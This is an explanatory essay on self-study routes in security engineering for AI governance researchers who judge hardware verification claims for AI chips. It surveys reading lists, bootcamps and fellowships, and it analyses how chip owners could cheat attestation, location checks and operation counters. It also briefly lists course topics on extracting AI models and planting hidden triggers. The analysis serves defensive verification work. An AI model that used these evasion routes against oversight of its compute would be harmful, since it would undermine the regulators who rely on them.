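# Self-study in security engineering, cryptography and hardware security for technical AI governance

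## What does a governance researcher need to judge?

Technical AI governance is technical analysis and tool-building that helps people design, check and enforce rules and agreements about artificial intelligence (AI). According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, the European think tank interface's summary of a paper by more than 30 specialists, policymakers often lack the technical understanding to see where to intervene and the tools to carry out their decisions. The paper lists six capacities, including verification and security, which both draw on the older discipline of security engineering, the design of systems that keep working when someone attacks them. A system that lets a government check how a company or a rival state uses its AI chips is a security system, because the party under inspection may want to cheat.

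Many of the people who write and assess such proposals have no security training. Ansari (2026) complains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that policy researchers, legal scholars and political scientists wrote nearly all the literature on hardware-level governance without engaging with the engineering in detail. Security specialists are scarce in the field, so governance researchers teach themselves through reading lists, textbooks, university courses, hardware labs and capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises, in which the learner breaks a deliberately weak system to obtain a secret string, the flag.

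### Proposals that rest on security

A verification claim is a statement that a method lets one party (the verifier) confirm a fact about another party's (the prover's) AI chips, training or use, even if the prover tries to deceive the verifier.

Most of these claims concern chips, because chips are physical objects, while anyone can copy data and algorithms. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in or around an AI chip that reports on its use or limits it. After a 2024 workshop with researchers from hardware security, machine learning and policy, O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, described four kinds:

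- reports on workloads, such as how much computation a training run used
- reports on how many chips a developer has linked at high speed, which training a large model requires
- reports on where a chip is
- offline licensing, under which a chip works only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence

Not all of this needs new silicon. O'Gara and colleagues include changes to firmware or drivers that use security features already on the chip.

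Attestation is a device's signed statement about its identity and the software it runs. It often comes with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, has one. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes how two parties that distrust each other could use such an environment to test a model. They agree on a test program that both can read, the developer supplies a secret model, the evaluator supplies secret test questions, and each side learns only the final score. The board adds that some states could probably break this secrecy.

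Another approach uses cryptographic proofs about training. In proof-of-learning, the developer saves snapshots of the model and records the data order during training. The verifier then re-runs a few stretches of training and checks that each leads from one snapshot to the next. Ansari notes that current schemes are heuristic, meaning nobody has proved that a cheat cannot forge a passable record. A zero-knowledge proof would convince the verifier that a computation gave a stated result without revealing anything else, but it takes far too much computation at the scale of frontier training.

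A side channel leaks information through timing, power use or other physical effects of a computation. Fault injection is an attack that makes a chip err, for example by disturbing its voltage or clock, to defeat a protection. Tamper evidence is a defence that makes interference leave traces an inspector can find, which is a more modest aim than preventing it.

### Three meanings of "verification"

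In the governance literature, "verification" means checking compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines it as any process by which states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. A newcomer who searches for a course on verification will mostly find courses that use the word in another sense.

Chip engineers also use the word "verification" for testing a design before manufacture. They simulate the circuit, feed it many inputs and compare its behaviour with the specification, because a mistake in finished silicon is slow and expensive to fix. Computer scientists use the word, usually in the phrase "formal verification", for a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification on every possible input.

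Neither of these involves a prover who wants to cheat. The design engineer is looking for honest mistakes, and the engineer's employer wants them found. A formal proof is about a model of the machine. For example, a proof that a chip's start-up code accepts only properly signed software would normally assume that the processor carries out each instruction as written. Fault injection breaks that assumption, so the chip can start software that isn't properly signed even though the proof is still valid.

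The meanings sometimes overlap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open problem how to check that a chip's scanned layout matches its design code. A state that does not trust the chip's supplier would need this check before relying on anything the chip reports.

### Splitting a claim into its parts

Take a short claim: "this chip can prove which program it ran." It has seven parts, and the sentence leaves most of them blank.

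| Part | What goes in the blank |
| --- | --- |
| Fact asserted | That the chip ran program P, and perhaps that it ran nothing else. Attestation usually supports something narrower: at a given moment, the chip had loaded software with a given fingerprint. |
| Prover | The chip's owner or operator: a company, a cloud provider, a state. |
| Verifier | A regulator, a customer or a rival state. |
| Evidence | A report that the chip signs with a secret key, plus the manufacturer's certificate for that key. |
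| Trusted components | The storage that holds the key, the start-up code that takes the fingerprint, the manufacturer, and the verifier's own list of acceptable fingerprints. |
| Threat model | The list of attackers, with their access, money and skill, that the system should withstand, and of those it need not. |
| Cost of cheating | What the prover must spend to produce false evidence, for one chip or for all of them, and the risk of discovery. |

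The prover is the chip's owner, although the claim is worded as if it were the chip. The owner may have several reasons to lie, and can work on the chip with tools in a private building for years. Ansari, citing a RAND report, points out that the H100's protections originated in cloud computing, where customers share machines, and that they do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack.

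Which components must be trusted depends on who the verifier is. An American regulator might be content to trust NVIDIA, but a Chinese one has good reason not to, and Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip methods. Even with the same chip and signed report, the claim is different for the Chinese regulator and much harder to defend.

An attestation that a chip ran P does not show that it ran nothing else. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into checking that declared uses of chips comply with the rules and checking that no undeclared uses exist, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. Attestation helps most directly with declared uses. It helps with undeclared uses in a known data centre only if the verifier can account for all of the chip's time. It does not help with hidden data centres, because chips there send the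 verifier no reports.

How much that last gap matters depends on how small a hidden site can be and still do harm. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that finding hidden chips is the first task to fail as sites shrink. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling plant that satellites can detect, while a site with the computing power of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure is uncertain because it comes from a single analysis of public data and assumes no concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if they were actively concealed.

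### Vocabulary and judgment

Vocabulary is the ability to define and use security terms correctly, without necessarily being able to test a claim. Judgment is the ability to say under which assumptions a verification claim holds, what would break it and what resources that would take. A reader with vocabulary can restate the example by saying that the chip's root of trust signs a measurement of its firmware and a remote party checks the signature. This is correct, but it doesn't help the reader decide whether to believe the claim. A reader with judgment looks for the assumption that, if false, would make the evidence worthless even though it still looked perfect.

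Location checks illustrate the difference. A server sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes *t* seconds, whatever answered is within *ct*/2 of the server, where *c* is the speed of light. An answer after 10 milliseconds came from at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari rates the software version of this method as near-term and attributes its resistance to spoofing to the speed-of-light limit.

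The physics behind the location check is sound, but the check shows where the key is, which may not be where the chip is. Suppose the owner extracts the chip's secret key and copies it to an ordinary computer in an approved city. The server then gets a quick, correctly signed answer while the chip works on another continent. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, name key extraction as the main security issue for on-chip location checks. They could not tell how well the H100 protects its key, and thought existing chips were probably insecure against the most capable states.

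Ansari shows the same skill on a different proposal. The engineer James Petrie designed an off-switch that scatters small security blocks across an AI chip, each of which stops part of the chip when its licence runs out. Ten thousand blocks of about 40,000 transistors each come to about 400 million, or half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. A reader who knows the vocabulary can correctly report that this overhead is tiny. Ansari went further and compared each block's 40,000 transistors with what makers of smartcards and payment terminals devote to defences against side channels and glitches. He judged that 40,000 looks tight once a block includes those defences too. This is only an informed estimate, since nobody has built the chip. It is also an example of transfer, which means using something learned in one setting to solve a different problem in another.

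Four questions separate the two kinds of reader, because no stock of definitions will answer them:

1. **Which component could fail without the verifier noticing?** For location checks it is the key storage.
2. **Does one successful attack defeat one chip or all of them?** A state laboratory can open a chip and rewire it, but Ansari thinks it implausible that even a state would do this thousands of times. A backdoor that someone inserts at the design stage or in the factory reaches a whole production run.
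3. **What could the prover do outside the view of the evidence?** Use other chips, for a start.
4. **Would cheating cost this prover more than it gains?** Scher and Thiergart assume states that might spend billions of dollars on evasion. They therefore want mechanisms that raise the cost of a violation by orders of magnitude, for example by making a forbidden training run take over 100 times as long.

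Asking the fourth question can also save a claim that might otherwise be rejected. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft, assumes two hostile states with the best hackers in the world. Its ideal is that evasion is either very likely to be discovered or too small to matter. A system can meet that standard even if it uses components that an attacker could break at some expense.

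A course or an exercise is worth a governance researcher's time to the extent that it makes these questions easier to answer.

### What a feasibility rating leaves out

Researchers can now look up feasibility ratings for verification mechanisms in several surveys. The most systematic for hardware is Ansari's taxonomy of 20 mechanisms, which draws on literature from 2022 to 2026. Some mechanisms appear twice because their variants differ.

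| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currently deployable: prototypes or products exist | Cloud usage and billing records; workload classification in cooperative clouds; coarse power monitoring; trade-data analysis | Physical inspection | Cloud access control; export controls; licensing through reporting rules |
| Near-term: needs engineering, no basic research | Workload classification that resists evasion; identity checks on cloud customers; location checks by software; chip registries | Remote attestation with commercial trusted execution environments | External limits on cluster size; controls on the chip supply chain |
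| Requires R&D: plausible, no working prototype | Counting operations on the chip | Workload attestation on AI chips; proof of training; reports from a tamper-proof processor beside the AI chip; remote attestation that resists states | Off-switches in chips; remote disablement; licensing that the chip enforces |
| Speculative: concept only | | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties | Networking limits inside chips; remote disablement, on political grounds |

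Ansari's main finding is that domestic regulators can do a good deal with the top row, while a treaty between rivals would need much of the third, with physical inspection as the notable exception. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and Ansari says that no experts were polled.

A mechanism's readiness depends on the adversary. Remote attestation is rated near-term with commercial products, but it requires R&D when the adversary is a state with physical access, and a treaty negotiator needs that second rating. Similarly, classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested them against users who disguise their work.

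Ansari sorts adversaries into three tiers. Commercial firms that want to dodge a licence fee will mostly try software methods, such as altering firmware or disguising workloads. Well-funded groups outside government can add power analysis and voltage glitches, using equipment that anyone can buy. States can also probe or edit circuits in a laboratory, but corrupting the supply chain is their more serious option. Ansari asks only that cheating cost more than complying for the first two tiers, and that cheating by states leave evidence. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of diversion but cannot physically prevent it.

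The ratings also depend on what is being proved. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of 20 mechanisms for governing AI systems in use, rates attestation that a model ran inside a trusted environment as near-term. Ansari puts workload attestation on AI chips a class lower, under R&D. These ratings are compatible because the near-term one concerns answering users' requests on cloud services, while Ansari's concerns proof about training runs, which span hundreds or thousands of chips. The sources behind Ansari's rating described protection for a single chip, but NVIDIA had already promised wider support in a later generation, so that reason for the lower rating may not last. *Beyond Training* also places two stronger forms of evidence, zero-knowledge proofs and hardware certificates for each output, under R&D.

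Much of the apparent disagreement between the broader surveys of 2025 comes from differences in what each group trusts. Harack and colleagues consider rules on data-centre computation unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that provers could get around both on-chip methods and external monitoring devices until research advances substantially, though they think whistleblower programmes and interviews could give some assurance with little preparation. One scheme that Harack and colleagues favour uses new, narrow-purpose hardware in data centres and a separate facility that both sides have inspected, so it does not depend on the security of secrets stored in today's AI chips, but someone would still have to build that equipment.

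Counting surveys is a poor substitute for this kind of reading, because the same people contribute to several of them. Aaron Scher co-wrote two of the 2024 and 2025 reports, Miles Brundage is also named on two, and both attended the expert roundtable behind the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief. Despite this overlap, the board found no consensus on hardware verification between states, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), published a year later by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has two stated goals, one of which is to find out where researchers agree and disagree on objectives, threat models and technical approaches.

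Governments and companies are acting before there is agreement. In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University judged timed location checks worth considering against chip smugglers. They expect the checks to generate leads and impose costs at a feasible price, but warn of significant shortcomings that have had too little attention. Their judgment concerns smugglers and export rules, and it would be a mistake to apply it to a treaty with a state that owns a chip laboratory. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require newer, AI-focused cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for confirming the identity and location of chips, which already covers more than 100,000 of them. The company calls the tool secure but does not say against whom.

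## Which reading lists and training programmes do governance researchers use?

In 2022, newcomers to technical AI governance had no obvious place to learn it, and career paths hardly existed. In *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022), Mauricio Baker, who later led a survey of treaty verification, cited one expert's estimate that the equivalent of 8 to 15 people worked full-time on the subject with large-scale AI risks in mind. Baker advised newcomers to take an introductory course in engineering or information security, or to try a small project.

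Researchers and nonprofits have produced reading lists, courses, bootcamps and fellowships for governance researchers. Most of the security material teaches people to protect an AI company from outsiders. In verification, the company or the state behind it may be the one cheating, so learners have to adapt much of this material to treat them as potential adversaries before it helps.

### Reading lists

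Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2023) is a 21-page reading list on compute, the computing power that AI needs. Heim last revised it fully in November 2023 and made small changes in 2024. Most entries concern the chip industry, export controls and forecasts of AI progress. Heim offered the list for readers to pick from rather than work through in order.

Only a few pages bear on verification claims. Heim listed two policy reports on hardware-enabled mechanisms. In one, from the American research institute RAND, Kulp and colleagues reviewed the threats to such mechanisms, the ways to attack them and the possible defences. There are three technical papers on verifying how developers use compute. One sets out Yonadav Shavit's 2023 scheme, in which AI chips regularly log a hash (a short fingerprint) of the model weights in their memory, so that an inspector can later check the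 developer's account of the training run. The other two are the original proof-of-learning paper and a paper on a related scheme for proving which data went into a model.

The part on hardware security contains a CSET report on arms control for AI, three broader works with passages on secure hardware or access control, and four specialised papers. Three of those four papers are about locking a neural network so that a thief can't use it, and the fourth is about tracing chips. A closing "bonus" part on information security has a career guide, a forum post and a podcast.

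The only book on Heim's reading list is *Chip War*, Chris Miller's history of the semiconductor industry. The list has no textbooks on security or cryptography and no exercises. Some entries are unfinished, such as "Verification", which has only a blog post about joint experiments in arms control and a note that it needs explanation. Heim also thought chip architecture was probably irrelevant to most projects. That may be true for work on export controls, but someone judging whether a chip's owner can extract a secret key from it needs to know where the chip stores the key.

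Someone who read the list carefully would have learned what people had proposed and, from the RAND report, some of the objections. The list would not have shown them whether they could find an objection on their own. It is also out of date, because nearly all the surveys of verification mechanisms appeared after its last full revision.

Nobody seems to maintain a successor, but surveys of the field now serve much of the same purpose. O'Gara and colleagues cover possible attacks and open questions for each mechanism and refer readers to three earlier overviews. The report by Harack and colleagues has separate parts on whether hardware can be verified, on secure enclosures around it, and on how two sides could check each other's hardware and code. Teachers have started to assign a little of this literature. The survey by Baker and colleagues is the only reading on verification in *AI Governance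 & Liability*, one week of a student-run programme at MIT, alongside readings on state AI laws and tort.

RAND's newer list, *Key Sources and Recommended Reading*, has a different purpose. It is an appendix to RAND's guide on AI security, with 48 entries for security teams, researchers and policymakers. Nearly half are frameworks and standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. The four guides to threat modelling are probably the most useful entries for a governance researcher, because they give a procedure for working out who might attack a system and how. The appendix has no general security textbook, no exercises and nothing specifically on cryptography or physical attacks on chips.

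It also almost always treats the AI developer as the party that needs protection. A typical entry, *Securing AI Model Weights* by Nevo and colleagues, explains how to prevent the theft of a valuable model. Following all of that advice would not stop a company from lying to an inspector about what it trained.

### BlueDot's governance course

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that runs free online courses on AI risk. Its *Frontier AI Governance* course takes about 40 hours over six days or six weeks. Each of its six units has four to five hours of readings and exercises, then a two-hour live small-group discussion led by someone who works in AI governance. Applicants need no technical background.

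Judging by its lesson titles, the course contains little security. None of the titles BlueDot Impact listed online in June 2026 mentions security, cryptography, hardware or verification. A lesson called "Evaluating Claims" is listed among lessons on testing AI models. The lesson on prospects for international governance, the most natural place for treaty verification, was labelled "wip" (work in progress) in June and still was in August. Titles are a crude measure, and the unit comparing governance proposals may well touch on chips, but 40 hours on this course will not include much practice with attestation.

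Earlier versions of the course had more on computing hardware. In *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, learners read a primer on AI chips and Heim's introduction to compute governance one week, and Shavit's scheme the next. The core readings for *Proposals to Govern AI*, a unit from a later BlueDot Impact version, included a long paper on computing power and governance, but Shavit's paper was no longer among them. The readings had shifted towards broad strategy, with titles such as *A Narrow Path* and *Keep The Future Human*.

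In the last unit, BlueDot Impact's *Finding Your Leverage Point*, learners spend an hour or two writing down what they now believe, and name two or three uncertainties that would change their view of what should be done. Then they ask their group for the strongest argument against their plan. This is relevant training, because looking for the belief that everything else depends on is very close to looking for the assumption that a verification claim depends on. A group of lawyers and economists can work out that a treaty depends on attestation, but if nobody in the group knows how a device stores its key, they can't settle whether a state could forge the attestation.

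### A bootcamp for people without a security background

AI Security Forum's *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security* comes closest to providing what such a group lacks. It is free, lasts two to six weeks and does not require a background in security. Each day covers one vulnerability and one defence. Participants start with a lecture, usually on a historical break-in that the defence might have prevented, then spend about seven hours building the defence in pairs. The summary syllabus covers ten days, and the first five are the most relevant to verification.

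Day one uses attack trees to map the routes into a complex system, with the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target as its case. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to reach it branching out below. The attacker's cost is the sum of the steps when all of them are needed, and the cost of the cheapest branch when the attacker can choose between branches.

For example, suppose an owner wants *n* chips abroad to pass a check that they are in an approved city. One branch of the attack tree is to extract the key from each chip, at a cost of *k* per chip, and answer the checks from ordinary computers in the city, at a cost of *d*. Another is to corrupt the manufacturer's certificates once, at a cost of *c*. The cheapest attack costs the smaller of *nk* + *d* and *c*. With invented figures of $50,000 per extraction and $20 million for the certificates, and *d* small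 enough to ignore, an owner of 100 chips would extract keys, while an owner of 1,000 would corrupt the certificates. The verifier can use the tree to see which costs to estimate, but has to get the estimates elsewhere.

**Attestation.** Day two covers remote attestation with a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip that many computers contain. As the machine starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before handing over control. The TPM folds each hash into a register by the rule

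new value = hash(old value, latest fingerprint).

Software can add to the TPM's register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so a later program cannot erase the record of an earlier one. A remote verifier sends a fresh random number, the TPM signs it together with the register's value, and the verifier compares the signed value with the expected one. Someone who has built this will have noticed that nothing checks the first piece of software in the chain, and that anyone with a copy of the TPM's key can sign any value they like.

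The historical case for this day is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges while the operators saw normal readings. An intruder was deceiving plant staff who would have wanted accurate readings. Under a treaty, the staff themselves may want a false report, and they have physical access to the machine.

**Confidential computing on GPUs.** The third day covers a trusted execution environment on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual kind of AI chip. The syllabus presents it as a defence against theft of model weights from the chip's memory. Governance proposals use the signed reports that this environment produces, so the lab work is directly relevant. But the environment does not protect against physical attack, and the summary syllabus lists no session on how a chip's owner could attack it with a probe.

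Day four of the syllabus covers side channels through Meltdown and Spectre, two families of processor flaws, made public in 2018, that let one program work out another's secrets from tiny differences in timing. The defence it teaches is hardware isolation between users, which does not help against an owner who measures the power supply from outside. A verifier may also want a side channel to exist as a source of evidence. For example, an inspector might use a data centre's power draw to estimate whether it is training a model, and the operator could attack this check by trying to smooth the power draw.

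On the fifth day, participants study XcodeGhost, a tampered copy of Apple's programming tools that put malicious code into ordinary apps in 2015. The syllabus covers supply-chain attacks in which someone alters software between its source and its use. A verifier who doubts the chip itself has a harder problem, because a signature on the software doesn't show whether someone changed the circuits in the factory.

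The second week is mostly about company networks, but it includes a day on credentials that work only on one device, which a location check needs. The case study is the 2011 breach of the security company RSA, in which intruders stole information about its customers' SecurID login tokens from RSA itself, without opening any tokens.

AI Security Forum says participants will find the bootcamp useful for "understanding how to evaluate security architecture proposals", including proposals that use hardware-based attestation. It offers no evidence, such as before-and-after test results or evaluations written by graduates. The claim is plausible up to a point, since a person who has spent a day building an attestation system should be able to name the components that someone must trust. But the exercises give participants a known vulnerability and have them build a defence the organisers have chosen,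 so they don't practise finding the vulnerabilities in a defence, which a reviewer has to do.

The entry requirement is also a little higher than it sounds, because the organisers expect most participants to be comfortable already with coding, basic networking or the command line. A political scientist with none of these skills would probably spend much of the first week learning the tools.

### The AI Security Bootcamps in London and Singapore

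The AI Security Bootcamp, a separate series, brought AI researchers to London in August 2025 to learn security. It planned a second round in Singapore for April 2026 to teach security professionals about AI.

*Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* (2025) advertised a four-week programme with 20 places. Applicants had to know deep learning and Python and pass a simple coding test, but could be fairly new to security. The programme began with cryptography and how to break it, Linux security, and attacks on network protocols. It then covered AI infrastructure, including a case study of a supply-chain attack, followed by attacks on AI models, such as extracting a model or planting a hidden trigger in it. Participants programmed in pairs for most of the day. In an optional last week, each could build a defence, replicate a major attack in a controlled setting, or try, with permission, to break into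 a system.

The Singapore programme was much shorter, at seven days for 10 to 12 people, with preparatory work on AI beforehand. Yet its syllabus is closer to the concerns of a governance researcher. It includes confidential computing on GPUs, the power, networking and physical security of data centres, a possible visit to one, hardware supply chains, and a session on securing against treaty violations. (It also has a session on "output verification using formal methods", which uses the word in the computer scientist's sense.)

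Only the Singapore bootcamp covered treaty verification, and it was for people who already had a security career. The organisers may have reasoned that a security engineer can learn the policy setting in a day, while a beginner would have no security skills to apply to it. The Singapore bootcamp's shorter length is weak evidence for this, because the reason could also be that employed professionals can rarely take four weeks off. Neither bootcamp suits a typical policy researcher, who would struggle with London's deep-learning requirement and lack the security experience for Singapore.

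### Fellowships and work on real proposals

Abbey Chaver, who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, thinks demand for people with this combination of skills exceeds supply. Chaver's *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* lists secure compute verification among four neglected problems that need more security specialists. Chaver gave this as a personal opinion after a "relatively shallow" investigation.

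MATS is the largest fellowship with a suitable track, and pairs emerging researchers with mentors, mainly in Berkeley and London. MATS's *Systems Security* describes a ten-week track whose autumn 2026 projects included verification by trusted execution environments or zero-knowledge proofs, and searches for side channels in GPUs, network switches, power supplies and chillers. Fellows finish with work that others can examine, such as a security audit, a demonstrated attack or a proposed verification protocol.

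Most of the track is for people who already have "real depth in systems or security work". MATS lists chip designers, cryptographers and people with experience of capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises among its strong past candidates. They use the fellowship more to apply their judgment than to develop it. Lucid Computing, which builds verifiable computing clusters, offers a MATS stream in which fellows can attack the trust assumptions behind attestation, including by working out what someone with physical access to the machine could achieve.

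Baker's stream at MATS is an exception, with no hard requirements and about an hour of meetings a week. One suggested project is to model how a GPU's power use varies with the share of its capacity that goes into useful AI computation. Another is to detect code that wastes a great deal of computation without affecting the results. A prover could cheat by declaring a wasteful program, secretly running an efficient one with the same output, and using the time saved for undeclared training. An inspector who re-ran the declared program would find nothing wrong. A fellow who worked on this for ten weeks would get practice in working out what a prover could do that the evidence would not show.

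MATS's *Policy and Governance* describes a separate track for people from law, economics or political science, which includes work on data-centre inspections and export controls. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is less specialised. Participants in its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* spend three months on a research project of their choice and attend seminars on the wider field.

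The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) planned a smaller fellowship for 2026, open to people with experience in either research or policy. *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) describes eight weeks of full-time work at $1,200 a week, with one week to choose a project and seven to carry it out. One example project is to find out whether today's AI chips are too insecure for remote verification, as people in the field commonly assume, or whether additions such as video surveillance would make them good enough. A fellow who took this project would have to judge which attacks a camera stops.

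There are also shorter, more open routes. *The Technical AI Governance Challenge* was a weekend hackathon in early 2026. One of its tracks was hardware verification and attestation, where teams built verification protocols or monitoring tools for prizes totalling $2,000 and a chance of an interview with Lucid Computing or MIRI. A weekend is long enough to build a prototype, but hardly long enough for anyone to attack it seriously. A learner can also start without applying anywhere. Naci Cankaya of MIRI wrote *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* partly to prompt corrections, and included questions for experts throughout the draft.

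There is almost no evidence that these reading lists and programmes improve judgment. No bootcamp seems to have published a retrospective that measures what its participants could do afterwards. The best figures come from MATS. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that participants rated a recent programme 9.4 out of 10 on average and that about 75% of fellows continue into a funded extension. The rating measures satisfaction. The extension rate is more informative, because someone has to think the work is worth funding, but MATS selects its fellows and most of them work on other subjects. Neither figure measures how much fellows improved at finding flaws in verification schemes.

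None of these programmes takes a beginner through labs and then has them critique a real verification proposal. Someone who wants both has to combine resources themselves, perhaps using longer free courses such as MIT's on secure hardware or exercise platforms such as pwn.college.

| Material | Time | Reading | Discussion | Labs | Review of real proposals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heim's list | Open-ended | 21 pages of links | None | None | Proposals to read, no task |
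| RAND's appendix | Open-ended | 48 entries, many of them standards | None | None | None |
| BlueDot Impact's course | 40 hours | 4–5 hours per unit, with exercises | 2 hours per unit | None | Broad strategies, not mechanisms |
| AI Security Forum's bootcamp | 2–6 weeks | Little | Morning lecture and questions | About 7 hours a day | None on the syllabus |
| AI Security Bootcamp, London | 4 weeks | Evenings | Lectures, talks with experts | Most of each day | None, but an optional own project |
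| AI Security Bootcamp, Singapore | 7 days | Preparatory work on AI | Lectures, guest speakers | Attack and defence exercises | A session on treaty violations |
| MATS, systems security | 10 weeks | As the project needs | Mentor meetings | Depends on the project | Audits, attacks, new protocols |
| MIRI fellowship | 8 weeks | As the project needs | Guidance from MIRI's team | Depends on the project | Yes, for example the security of existing chips |
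| Hackathon | A weekend | Little | Talks | Building a prototype | Own proposals only |

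## What do security engineering textbooks teach about verification?

The most useful textbook for judging verification claims is probably Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering* (third edition, 2020). Anderson taught at Cambridge after working in banking and on prepayment electricity meters, and much of the book is about how systems failed once real customers, criminals and staff started using them. Every chapter is free on Anderson's website, as are fifteen videos from a class at the University of Edinburgh. Edinburgh's *Week 8* (2026), a lecture on assurance, still links to Anderson's chapter on the subject.

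The publisher O'Reilly lists *Security Engineering, 3rd Edition* (2020) as intermediate to advanced, with 1,232 pages and a reading time of almost 44 hours. A governance researcher can start with the three consecutive chapters on metering, nuclear weapons and seals, which total 74 pages and would take under three hours at that pace. The chapters on tamper resistance and assurance are the next most relevant.

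Anderson examines a system's policy, mechanisms, assurance and incentives. The policy is what the system should achieve, and the mechanisms are the means of achieving it, such as ciphers and locks. Assurance is an estimate of the likelihood that the system won't fail in a particular way. Incentives are the reasons people have to guard the system properly or to attack it. In *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), Anderson calls incentives critical and notes that formal assessments often leave them out.

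Procedures can fail just as badly as mechanisms. If one person misses an error one time in ten, five independent checkers should all miss it only once in 100,000 times. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes how five checks failed in 2007, when the US Air Force flew six live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake. The schedule was out of date, the ground crew neither waited for the inspection nor looked through the glass portholes, the control centre ignored the identification numbers, and the navigator didn't look at the wing with the live missiles. The calculation assumes that the checks are independent, but people slack off when they know that somebody else will check. Supporters of a treaty proposal with five layers of verification would make the same mistake if they simply multiplied the failure rates.

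### How truck drivers cheat the tachograph

The chapter closest to AI governance is *Monitoring and Metering*, because most of the devices it covers belong to people with an incentive to falsify the readings. When James Watt licensed his steam engine patents, his inspectors calculated the royalties by reading a sealed counter of the engine's revolutions. A chip that counts its own operations and signs the total for a regulator would serve much the same purpose.

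Anderson's most detailed case is the tachograph, which records a truck's speed and its driver's working hours. European law requires one because tired drivers cause accidents. The driver often wants to work longer than the law allows, and the haulage company often colludes. Anderson gives figures from a survey of 1,060 convictions, made when tachographs still recorded on waxed paper. The last column of the table applies the same categories to AI chips, which Anderson does not discuss.

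| Where the fraud happened | Share of convictions | Method on trucks | Possible equivalent on AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator's procedures | About 70% | Swapping trucks halfway, or writing down a misleading starting point | Splitting one training run between several companies |
| Sensor, cable and power | About 20% | Unscrewing the gearbox sensor, shorting its cable, fitting a blown fuse | Using operations that the counter does not count |
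| Calibration of the instrument | About 6% | Miscalibration, usually with the fitter's help | Resetting the counter with a maintenance key |
| Hidden electronics | Under 1% | A radio-controlled device in the cable that lowers the recorded speed | Altering the count before the chip signs it |

Dundee and Southampton are 500 miles apart, a ten-hour trip that one driver is not allowed to make every day. In the swap, two drivers set out from opposite ends, meet at Penrith, exchange trucks, put in fresh charts and drive home. Each driver's charts then make it look as if he spent every other night in Penrith, even though the tachographs worked perfectly and nobody touched a seal.

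These percentages cover only frauds that led to convictions. The figure for the radio-controlled device is probably much too low, since the device is extremely hard to find. The survey also provides no evidence about attacks on cryptography, because the paper system used no cryptography.

From 2006, new trucks had digital tachographs with smartcards. The rules required encryption between the gearbox sensor and the recording unit, to defeat the cheating device fitted in the cable between them. Suppliers of that device then developed a box that simulates a gearbox. The driver unscrews the real sensor and places it in the box, where electromagnets feed it false pulses, which the sensor encrypts correctly. Encryption doesn't stop this attack because it protects a measurement only after the sensor has made it. None of the attacks on digital tachographs that Anderson describes involves breaking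 the cipher.

### The same questions for a chip that counts operations

Suppose a treaty requires states to report every training run above 10²⁶ operations, and every AI chip signs a count of the operations it has done. Given the tachograph figures, the first concern should probably be how the operator uses the chips, though a reader with a background in cryptography is likely to worry first about forged signatures.

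A developer could train a model for 4 × 10²⁵ operations at one company and hand the saved model to a second company and then a third for the same amount of training at each. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is over the limit, but each company is well under it. Every company's count is already accurate, so a better counter would not help. The verifier would have to connect the three companies' records, much as Dutch inspectors compare a haulage company's timesheets with its fuel and delivery records.

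The counter's reliability also depends on what it measures. If it counts only one kind of instruction, a programmer may be able to do the same arithmetic with another kind. If it estimates computation from the chip's clock or power use, the owner can interfere with either.

Someone also has to test AI chips, replace dead ones and perhaps reset their counters. Mechanics have special workshop cards for digital tachographs. A mechanic who uses one to wind the clock back from 10 July to 8 July makes the entries for the 9th and 10th unreadable. A proposal for counters on AI chips should specify who would hold an equivalent card and whether that person works for the prover.

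It should also specify what happens when a counter breaks. A truck driver can destroy a driver card with the truck's 24-volt supply, and may then drive for 15 days while waiting for a new one. Static electricity destroys perhaps 1% of cards a year anyway, so it is hard to prosecute a driver who does this occasionally. One make of prepayment electricity meter in South Africa had a worse problem. It jumped to maximum credit when the voltage fell from 220 to 180 volts, and children in Soweto learned to cause this by throwing steel chains over the power lines. Nobody had specified a test for low voltage, and the manufacturer nearly went bankrupt after engineers had to pull out and reprogram 100,000 meters.

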